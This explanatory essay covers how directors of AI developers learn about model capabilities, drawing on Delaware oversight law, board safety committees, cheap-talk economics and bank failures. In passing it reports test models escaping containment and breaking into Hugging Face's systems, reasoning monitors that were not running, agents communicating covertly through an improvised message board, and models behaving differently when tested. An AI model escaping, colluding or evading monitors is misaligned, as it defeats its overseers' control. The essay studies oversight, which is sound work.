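# How boards of AI developers learn what their models can do: information rights, safety committees and technical advisers

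## What directors need to know about an AI model, and how it reaches them

A company's board of directors holds final legal authority over it. At a company that develops advanced AI, that authority covers decisions such as whether to train a more powerful model, let staff use it or release it to the public. These decisions depend on what the model can do, which directors can seldom find out for themselves. Most serve part-time and rely on reports that start with engineers several levels below them and pass through the executives whose work the board oversees. Developers, legislators and shareholders have tried to improve that flow of information through measures such as legal rights to information, board safety committees, compulsory reports and technical advisers who answer to the board.

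### Boards, managers and public purposes

Directors appoint a chief executive and other officers, known as management, to run the company day to day. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state that is Anthropic's legal home according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places the business of every corporation "under the direction of" its board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. According to the guide, directors need to read only what is material to the decision in front of them, but they must read it critically.

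A board can delegate work to a committee of one or more directors, which may exercise most of the board's powers. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees and carefully chosen experts tell them. Nobody could govern a large company without some such rule, but it means that a director can meet the legal standard and still hold a false belief about the company's main product. No other body is there to catch the error. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which compares AI developers with older industries, describes the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions.

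Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. A model that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers therefore bears on the directors' duty even if it never costs the stockholders money. The statute protects a balancing decision if it is "both informed and disinterested" and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it, so directors have a selfish reason to want good information. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,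 recounts how the court applied that protection in a dispute over a sale of control. The public has little means of enforcing the directors' duty, though, because only stockholders can sue over it, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

OpenAI has a further layer of governance, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* sets out the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the operating company's directors, and those directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a release. But the Foundation has no independent source of information about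 the models, since most of the same people sit on both boards and what they know about a model comes from the company that built it.

### The facts and the decisions that depend on them

Much of what directors need to know about a model comes from capability evaluations, which test what it can do, especially dangerous things such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for quick automated tests on every model it covers, and for slower "deep dives" in which, for example, experts probe the model by hand. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out (researchers call this elicitation).

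OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. It defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model at the High level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a model at this level.

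Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model in September 2026. Written policies cover internal deployment unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers internal use in only some cases.

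Directors need to understand the model for at least five decisions. The earliest concern training, because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. To judge such a pause, a director has to know how capable the unfinished model might become and how well the training environment contains it. For internal deployment, the director needs to know what the model can access inside the company and who is monitoring it. The decision to release a model depends on whether the safeguards match its capabilities. Security spending depends on the same facts, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is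 worth stealing and expensive to guard. Finally, to decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, directors need to know from other sources whether the chief executive's account of the other four matters has been complete.

Decisions about a model can come quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet them. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. A board that met once a quarter could have missed all of this. Neither announcement before the release mentions a decision by directors.

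### One finding on its way up

Suppose a company is testing a new model. An evaluator tells the model to break into a copy of a well-defended corporate network and fetch a file. It succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, with no human help. The evaluator stopped every attempt after six hours to save money, and several of the failed ones were still making progress. If her summary gives only a 15% success rate, it omits these conditions at the first step in the reporting chain. It also omits that an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

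The safety team then compares the result with the company's safety framework. The framework's top level is for models that can break into many real systems, and the test used one simulated network. After two days of argument, the team concludes that the model falls short of that level, though two members disagree. The team's report gives the conclusion but leaves out the argument, so those higher up don't learn that the judgment was close and disputed.

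The executive in charge of the launch reads the report as clearance. The team had suggested three more weeks of testing, but he decides against it because the launch date is near, and adds some monitoring as a precaution. In his paper for the board, he says the model is below the critical cyber level and promises stronger safeguards at release, but does not mention the suggestion of more testing.

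The safety committee receives the paper four days before it meets. Its members see a conclusion and a list of safeguards, and nobody asks for a longer test because there is no hint that one was possible. The committee's chair then takes five minutes to tell the full board that the committee has reviewed the model and has no objection. By then, staff have been using the model for six weeks. Although nobody wrote anything false, the directors believe that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, while the evaluator thinks it probably can.

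OpenAI's written procedure follows roughly this pattern. Test results, with any observations that affect how to read them, go into a Capabilities Report. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the report and makes a recommendation, executives approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The instruction to include such observations guards against the loss at the first step of the invented case, but it does not determine how much of that information remains in the papers directors read.

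### A wrong picture in a working system

Accident researchers have described the kind of failure that occurred in the invented boardroom. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a company's management, acts on a process according to its beliefs about the state of that process. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls those beliefs the process model. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the process model no longer matches reality, and the controller takes dangerous actions that would be safe if its beliefs were correct. This can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

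Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside, because earlier tests had shown this, but the composition of the pellets had changed since then. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat, and it blew up. The relief valves and the automatic protection system had all worked as designed.

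*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to AI systems and includes failures that arise from governance and organisational structure. A board fits this scheme as a controller that acts slowly, has few ways to intervene, and is too far from the process to observe it directly.

A board's process model can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different fix. The first is that nobody measured the relevant fact, which only more measurement can fix. At Moerdijk, nobody retested the catalyst after its composition changed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Even a director with access to every company file would have found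 no alerts from those monitors, because they were not running.

Someone may also measure the fact wrongly. The Moerdijk reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hotspots, and the evaluator in the invented example stopped her test too early. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the test's material in training, a problem known as contamination. It built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. To guard against bad measurement, directors need somebody to examine the method as well as the score.

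Sometimes a measurement is sound but does not reach the people who need it. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, and Leveson asks whether that knowledge ever entered the company's safety information system. She also discusses an explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where assessments found that the culture discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to management. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about earlier failures to contain models in testing. To address this kind of problem, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team, independent of senior management, that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board.

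The last kind of failure is that the information arrives but the recipient does not understand it. The Moerdijk operators saw alarms and swings in pressure and took them for a normal start-up. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. Those were specialists looking at their own systems, and part-time directors reading a two-page summary are less likely to recognise a problem. An audit team may not help much, since *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that internal auditors can lack expertise in technical risks. All four failures look the same to a director, who in each case sees no bad news.

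### Rights, duties and habits

Most reforms of the information chain are meant to get facts passed on. An information right is a legal or contractual entitlement to ask for and receive a company's information. A reporting duty obliges managers to send the board certain information without being asked. A habit of asking is what directors do in practice, whatever their powers. In the invented company, an information right would not have helped, because no director knew there was a longer test to ask about. A duty to report the safety team's conclusion would not have helped either, since the executive did report it. A duty to pass on test conditions and dissent would have worked, and so would one director who asked of every evaluation what the testers had not tried and who had disagreed.

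Developers differ a good deal in what they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies and found full or partial oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. OpenAI scored 90%, partly because its committee can require reports and information from executives, which is an information right. Anthropic, which had no designated risk committee, scored 25%. Its board receives the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards, which is closer to a reporting duty. Naver, a South Korean company, also scored 90%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. These scores grade written policies, and a board may ask for more or less than its policy promises.

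Delaware's oversight duty puts some pressure on directors themselves, since it requires them to set up a system that reports central risks to them and to heed those reports. It is harder for outsiders to learn how often directors go further and ask for information. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony on this from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the request itself delayed the model.

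## What the law entitles directors to see and requires them to ask

Kolter's committee could ask for more data because OpenAI's rules gave it that power. Directors of a Delaware corporation have a right to information even without such rules, and Delaware law governs the boards of most US AI developers, wherever their offices are. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets any director examine the company's books and other records for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. Each director holds this right individually, so a lone dissenter has the same right as the chair. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order the inspection. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper.

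Judges read the right broadly. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, describes a director's access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of the other directors. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* reports that the Court of Chancery reaffirmed the principle in January 2019, in a case involving John Schnatter, the founder of Papa John's and a director who had fallen out with the rest of the board. The court added that colleagues who had used personal phones and e-mail accounts to discuss his position should expect to hand over those messages. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a chat thread in which two evaluators argue that a test stopped too early.

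A company can refuse if the director wants the records for something other than the board's work, but mixed motives do not necessarily defeat a request. In a case filed in 2023, a director with lawsuits pending in Florida and Delaware refused to answer questions about a state agency's investigation, so a magistrate of the Delaware Court of Chancery made him prove that his main purpose was proper. He did, and the magistrate recommended that he get records despite his other purposes. A board can also withhold its lawyers' advice from a director once they are openly in conflict, as the court explained in *Kalisman v. Friedman* in 2013.

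Section 220(d) covers existing records. It does not require anyone to run a longer test, explain a result or tell the director which file to ask for.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on others in good faith, but it also creates some legal risk for those who look further. When the information comes from an outside expert, the director must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) adds that the reliance itself must be reasonable. A director who has read an engineer's memo contradicting the chief executive's summary would struggle to show good-faith reliance on the summary, while one who never saw the memo would not.

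### Who can demand what

Others have weaker rights to information than directors do. A board observer attends meetings and receives board papers but has no vote. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that elects a majority of the company's directors, have a contractual right to information. Ordinary stockholders have a statutory right, which Delaware narrowed in 2025.

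| Person | What they can demand | Source of the right | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Nearly any company record | Section 220(d) | The company can refuse if it proves an improper purpose |
| Committee member | The same, plus whatever the committee has power to order | Section 220(d) and the board's resolution | The board decides the committee's powers |
| Board observer | What the observer's agreement provides | Contract | No right of inspection as a director |
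| Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the trust's agreement with Anthropic provides | Contract | No right of inspection as a director |
| Ordinary stockholder | A fixed list of formal documents | Section 220(b) | The stockholder must prove a proper purpose and ask for specific records |

Stockholders are now entitled mainly to the company's charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors in connection with their decisions, and recent financial statements. If a company has no minutes, the court can order the nearest equivalent, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog. To get anything else, such as engineers' e-mails, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. An evaluation log that never reached the board is therefore very hard for a stockholder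 to obtain.

Stockholders commonly inspect a company's records before suing its board. If the records show that directors never discussed a danger, that failure can become the main basis of the case.

### The oversight duty, from kickbacks to aircraft

The oversight duty gives directors a reason to use their right to inspect records. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this doctrine as built around information. Judges developed it in lawsuits that stockholders brought on the company's behalf, mostly after deaths or large fines. Nearly all the rulings came before trial, when a court assumes the stockholders' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue.

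The duty takes its usual name from Caremark, a health-care company whose payments to doctors prosecutors treated as illegal rewards for referring patients. In 1994 a grand jury indicted the company, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud the next year and paid about $250 million in all. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, who thought the claim against the directors was weak, approved a settlement that brought modest changes in governance and no money from them. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate reporting system, and that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

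Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they are liable only if they know they are neglecting their duty. AmSouth's board had a compliance programme and received reports from it, so the claim failed.

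*Stone* also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, and The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains the practical consequences. Delaware companies routinely include a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause does not cover disloyalty, so a director who consciously disregards the need for oversight may have to pay damages personally. However, plaintiffs must show bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough.

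For years almost no such claim survived a motion to dismiss. That began to change in June 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal of a stockholder's suit in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker whose contaminated ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people and led the company to recall all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). The lower court had reasoned that the stockholder was really complaining that the company's food-safety controls had worked badly, not that it had none.

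Blue Bell had controls in its factories, but according to the complaint none of them included reporting to the board. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. Managers had given the board some favourable news about food safety but not the alarming test results. The Delaware Supreme Court stressed that Blue Bell made a single product and could survive only if customers trusted that product to be safe. Courts and lawyers now call risks of this kind "mission critical", and a board that makes no effort to monitor them itself may be acting in bad faith.

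### What Boeing's directors did not know about the 737 MAX

In Boeing, the court considered a much larger company and a more technical product. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

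The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes a board that had very little information about aircraft safety. No committee was responsible for safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial matters. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and no rule required managers to report on it. When managers chose to write to the board, they mostly sent favourable news or discussed business strategy. They had seen warning signs about the aircraft, but these never reached the directors.

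While Boeing was developing the MAX, its directors discussed the aircraft's cost and schedule but did not request regular information about its safety. After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the aircraft was safe. The full board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors decided to postpone their own investigation while the regulators did their work.

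Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds from *Stone*. The complaint supported an inference that they had made no good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring safety, and another that they had ignored a glaring warning by treating the Lion Air crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem. The directors pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated Boeing's aircraft, but Zurn held that satisfying a regulator does not discharge the board's own duty to monitor. She also drew on public statements by David Calhoun, then the lead director, who had described a prompt and active response that the board's records did not support. The *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* objected that she had ruled on a partial record.

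The parties settled, so the allegations never went to trial. Zurn (2026) sets out the terms in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, her opinion in a later case. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to have a board committee on aerospace safety, extensive reporting to that committee, and at least three directors with relevant expertise. It also agreed to separate the posts of chief executive and chair. The claim therefore changed how the board received information, but only after both crashes.

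The 2021 ruling let the stockholders pursue Boeing's directors but not its officers. In January 2023, in a case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers have an oversight duty too. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas and pass serious warnings upwards. In March he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the duty covers an officer's own domain. At an AI developer, a head of safety who deliberately hid an alarming evaluation from the board could breach it. The launch executive in the invented case, who left out a suggestion of more testing,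 probably did not breach it, because nothing shows that he acted in bad faith.

### Is catastrophic model risk "mission critical"?

These cases supply an argument about companies that develop advanced AI:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the board itself monitors mission-critical risks.
2. A risk is mission critical if the company's business depends on keeping it under control, as Blue Bell's did on safe ice cream and Boeing's on safe aircraft.
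3. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models in the same way.
4. A model that helped someone kill large numbers of people, or that escaped its developer's control, could ruin the developer as well as harming others.
5. Directors know about these dangers, because their companies' own safety frameworks describe them.
6. Directors of such a company must therefore try to set up a system that reports dangerous capabilities and the state of safeguards to the board.

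Premise 5 is the easiest to defend, since a director can hardly claim ignorance of a danger for which the company has published thresholds. Premise 2 is less secure because Delaware's courts have given no clear test for which risks are mission critical, according to Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Premise 3 fits a company that sells little except AI models, but it is harder to apply to Alphabet or Microsoft, which have large businesses that would exist without them. No final Delaware decision has applied the oversight duty to AI, according to Akerman's *Operational AI Washing*, so the conclusion is an analogy from cases about food and aircraft.

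The analogy is weakest where those industries are most heavily regulated. Delaware judges distinguish between breaking the law, which directors may never knowingly allow, and business risk, which directors may weigh as they think best. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to reach its customers. The court treated how much effort a company puts into stopping criminals as a business decision when no law sets a requirement. Zurn notes that the judge knew of no Delaware decision that had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case.

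Much of what people fear from advanced AI resembles the SolarWinds case, because a criminal might steal a model or use it to attack a hospital without the developer having broken any law. AI safety statutes can make this danger a matter of legal compliance, but only where they cover it. However, Zurn's 2026 opinion also quotes a broader test, under which a warning counts if it shows that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A plaintiff suing an AI developer would rely on the second part of that test.

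Proving bad faith is the larger obstacle, as Boeing's second case shows. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Stockholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations drawn from three years of reports to the board. The reports described debris left in aircraft, defective parts from a supplier, inexperienced workers and retaliation against staff who raised concerns. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She reasoned that if every such report counted as an ignored warning, careful reporting would become evidence against directors. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), partners at the firm that defended Boeing, note that she dismissed the whole case with prejudice, so the stockholders cannot bring the same claims again.

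Her reasoning makes sense as a rule about personal liability, because the alternative would encourage directors to keep reports away from the board. But it requires little of directors once the reports arrive. The board's papers mentioned that the FAA had opened formal actions against Boeing. The stockholders argued that these concerned missing records of removed parts, a problem that contributed to the blowout. Zurn did not count them as a warning, because the complaint did not show that directors knew what the actions were about. A director who never asked about them was therefore in no worse a legal position than one who had, and possibly in a better one. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith remains hard to plead even after major events.

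The duty leaves room for a reporting system that exists mainly on paper. In *Marchand*, the court let the claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The decision did not make directors liable for weak controls. An AI developer with a safety committee, regular time on the board's agenda and a long quarterly report would probably satisfy the duty even if the report badly understated what its models could do. A court would read the minutes to see whether the directors had tried to monitor the risk, and would have no reason to check the report's accuracy by rerunning the evaluations.

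Boeing's reformed system was substantive. Reports of serious incidents were supposed to reach directors within 24 hours where practicable, and members of the safety committee planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place within two weeks of the blowout. None of this could have warned directors about that particular aircraft. Workers had removed four bolts to open the door plug and had not put them back. There was nothing to report because the workers made no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection.

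## Why executives may tell a board less than they know

Boeing's directors could not have learned about the missing bolts, because nobody had recorded their removal. In other cases an executive has the facts and passes on only some of them. Some omissions are innocent, since directors cannot read every log and any summary leaves things out. But an executive whose goals differ slightly from the board's can also gain from being vague, without saying anything false. Economists have modelled when this happens, and research on banks offers a partial test.

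### Advice in exchange for control

Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and the two jobs can conflict. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a model of this conflict on four assumptions. Chief executives value control and so dislike interference. They welcome advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with them. Better information improves both the board's advice and its monitoring. The board depends on the chief executive for facts about the company.

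In the model, shareholders first choose how independent their board will be. When a non-routine decision comes up, the chief executive learns something about the options. If the board doesn't learn it too, the chief executive decides whether to share it. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the option it prefers; otherwise the chief executive chooses after hearing the board's advice. Independent boards monitor harder in this model because their members' careers do not depend on the chief executive.

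To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the advice of a well-informed board and loses 10 if the board overrules them. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of being overruled from 10% to 20%. The added expected loss is 1, less than the gain from advice, so the chief executive is better off disclosing. With a strict board, disclosure raises the chance from 30% to 60%. The added expected loss is 3, more than the gain, so the chief executive is better off keeping quiet. The strict board then still overrules the chief executive 30% of the time, but without knowing what the chief executive knows.

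Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may get better returns with a friendlier board, and that rules requiring more independence can hurt them. But if a company's mistakes could injure people who own none of its shares, a friendly board serves those people less well than it serves shareholders, because it intervenes less even though executives tell it more.

Punishing a chief executive for silence may not solve the problem. Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive who reports nothing may have nothing to report, and that part-time directors may not know what information they need. The directors of the invented AI company, for example, did not know to ask about a longer test.

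In the model's terms, a safety committee with power to halt releases is a strict monitor. A halt hurts the executive in charge of a launch, and a committee of outsiders may have little advice to offer on how to run one, so the executive risks a lot by being candid and gains little. Even a request for more data can delay a release, as Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee shows. Formal vetoes have another drawback. Adams and Ferreira cite Joseph Bower, who argued in 2002 that a board that outvotes its chief executive has more or less fired that person. Directors who share his view will rarely use a veto.

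This does not show that a committee is better off without the power to halt a release, because the model covers only information that executives are free to withhold. A committee that gets test results directly from the testers depends less on executives' goodwill. Adams and Ferreira also find that the trade-off disappears when separate bodies do the advising and the monitoring, as in the two-tier boards of some European countries. They suggest that committees can achieve some of the same separation. The chief executive can then talk freely to the advisers, but a committee that only monitors has no advice to offer in return for information and has to get its facts some other way.

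The model also assumes that the chief executive gets information without effort or expense. Adams and Ferreira deliberately set aside the possibility that a strict board discourages managers from finding things out. At an AI developer, such a board might lead managers to skip a test for dangerous capabilities because the result could stop a launch.

### How a small difference in aims blurs a report

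An executive and a board can want almost the same thing and still be unable to communicate precisely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who has to act on them. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. The paper proves that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired an error in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

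When the model is applied to a planned release, the true safety of proceeding is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the executive knows this number. The board chooses how far to go, from 0 (no release) to 1 (a release without restrictions), and wants its choice to equal the true safety. The executive wants the board to go 0.05 further. If the true safety is 0.60, the board's ideal choice is 0.60 and the executive's is 0.65. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the board's choice and that side's ideal.

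Exact reports cannot last in this setting. If the board believed every figure, the executive would add 0.05 to each. The board would learn to subtract 0.05, the executive would add more, and eventually the board could learn nothing from the figures. A vague report that gives only a range is more stable, because the executive can exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, and that may lead the board to go further than even the executive wants.

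When the board hears a range, its best choice is the midpoint. At the boundary between two ranges, the executive must be indifferent between the two reports, or the boundary would move. The executive's ideal choice at that point is 1/20 above the boundary, so it must be exactly halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has width *w* and the upper one has width *v*, their midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *v*/2 above it, which puts the halfway point (*v* − *w*)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to 1/20 gives *v* = *w* + 1/5, so each range is 1/5 wider than the one below it.

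Three ranges have widths of *w*, *w* + 1/5 and *w* + 2/5. The widths must add up to 1, so *w* = 2/15 and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth range would not fit, because the upper three alone would need at least 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5. The executive can therefore send at most three distinct messages. The labels in the table are only examples.

| Message | True safety | Share of cases | Board's choice |
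|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 0.13 | 13% | 0.07 |
| "Doubtful" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 33% | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 0.47 to 1 | 53% | 0.73 |

Bad news reaches the board fairly precisely, but the most favourable message, "safe", covers more than half of all cases. The executive describes a release with a true safety of 0.50 the same way as one at 0.95, and the board settles on 0.73 for both. For the release at 0.50, that is higher than even the executive wanted, which was 0.55. But "doubtful" would have led the board to 0.30, which is further from 0.55 than 0.73 is, so the executive says "safe", which is true as both sides understand the word.

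The three messages cut the board's average squared error to 0.016, from 0.083 with no report at all. Halving the difference in aims to 1/40 allows a fourth message and shrinks the top range to 40% of cases. If the difference reaches 1/4, the executive can convey nothing useful. Three messages is the best case rather than a forecast, because the model also has less informative outcomes, including one in which the board ignores everything it hears.

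If the board let the executive decide, every choice would be 0.05 too high, a squared error of only 0.0025. The board therefore does better by deferring to a well-informed executive with a slight bias than by overruling one based on a vague report. But this argument requires the board to know that the bias is slight, and directors who cannot measure a model's safety may not be able to judge that either. If the bias were 0.3, deferring would be worse for the board than deciding with no report at all.

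### What Silicon Valley Bank's board heard

Banks are useful for studying filtering because supervisors can examine their internal papers. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested mainly in long-dated securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed the failure, including its own part in it.

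The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of that review concludes that management did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals under stress, but management's updates to the board did not properly highlight this until November. Managers also switched to less cautious assumptions in those tests. When the bank exceeded a limit on interest-rate risk, as it had on and off since 2017, they changed an assumption about its deposits instead of reducing the risk. A director could read a correctly calculated figure without noticing that the method had changed.

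Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share performance and took no account of risk. Sobel and Crawford's model starts from this kind of difference in aims, though here the board had helped create it. The reviewers found that the directors themselves put short-term profit ahead of managing risk.

Silicon Valley Bank's board had a formal way to learn about risks without going through the chief executive. The chief risk officer reported to the board's Risk Committee, which was also responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing that officer, according to company filings cited by Fortune (2023). But in a May 2022 letter, made public after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the board that the committee had not met privately with the officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the officer's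 performance. They also found that the committee received limited and inconsistent reports, that directors did not press hard enough for better ones, and that the Audit Committee had not made clear what reporting it needed.

The problem persisted even though the bank's risk committee had more than doubled its meetings, to 18, according to Legal Dive's report on the bank's 2023 proxy statement.

Deliberate withholding cannot explain the whole failure, because many people inside the bank had not understood the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a more detailed part of the review, describes a year-long programme to bring the bank's risk management up to the standard for large banks. The consultants who helped to run the programme had designed it badly, and the board, management and the chief risk officer all failed to notice that it was not working.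 The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank did not find a successor until December. Even supervisors, whose pay did not depend on the bank's profits, rated its liquidity satisfactory that August. The reviewers established that the board's papers lacked important information, but not how much of it managers knew and held back.

### Did banks with strong risk officers do better?

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 US banks in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher shareholder returns, and higher profit relative to shareholders' equity, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer also reported directly to the board, so having that line on an organisation chart is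 clearly not enough.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much weight banks gave to risk management. They built an index from the filings of 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The index covered the standing of the risk officer and the quality of the board's oversight of risk. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen).

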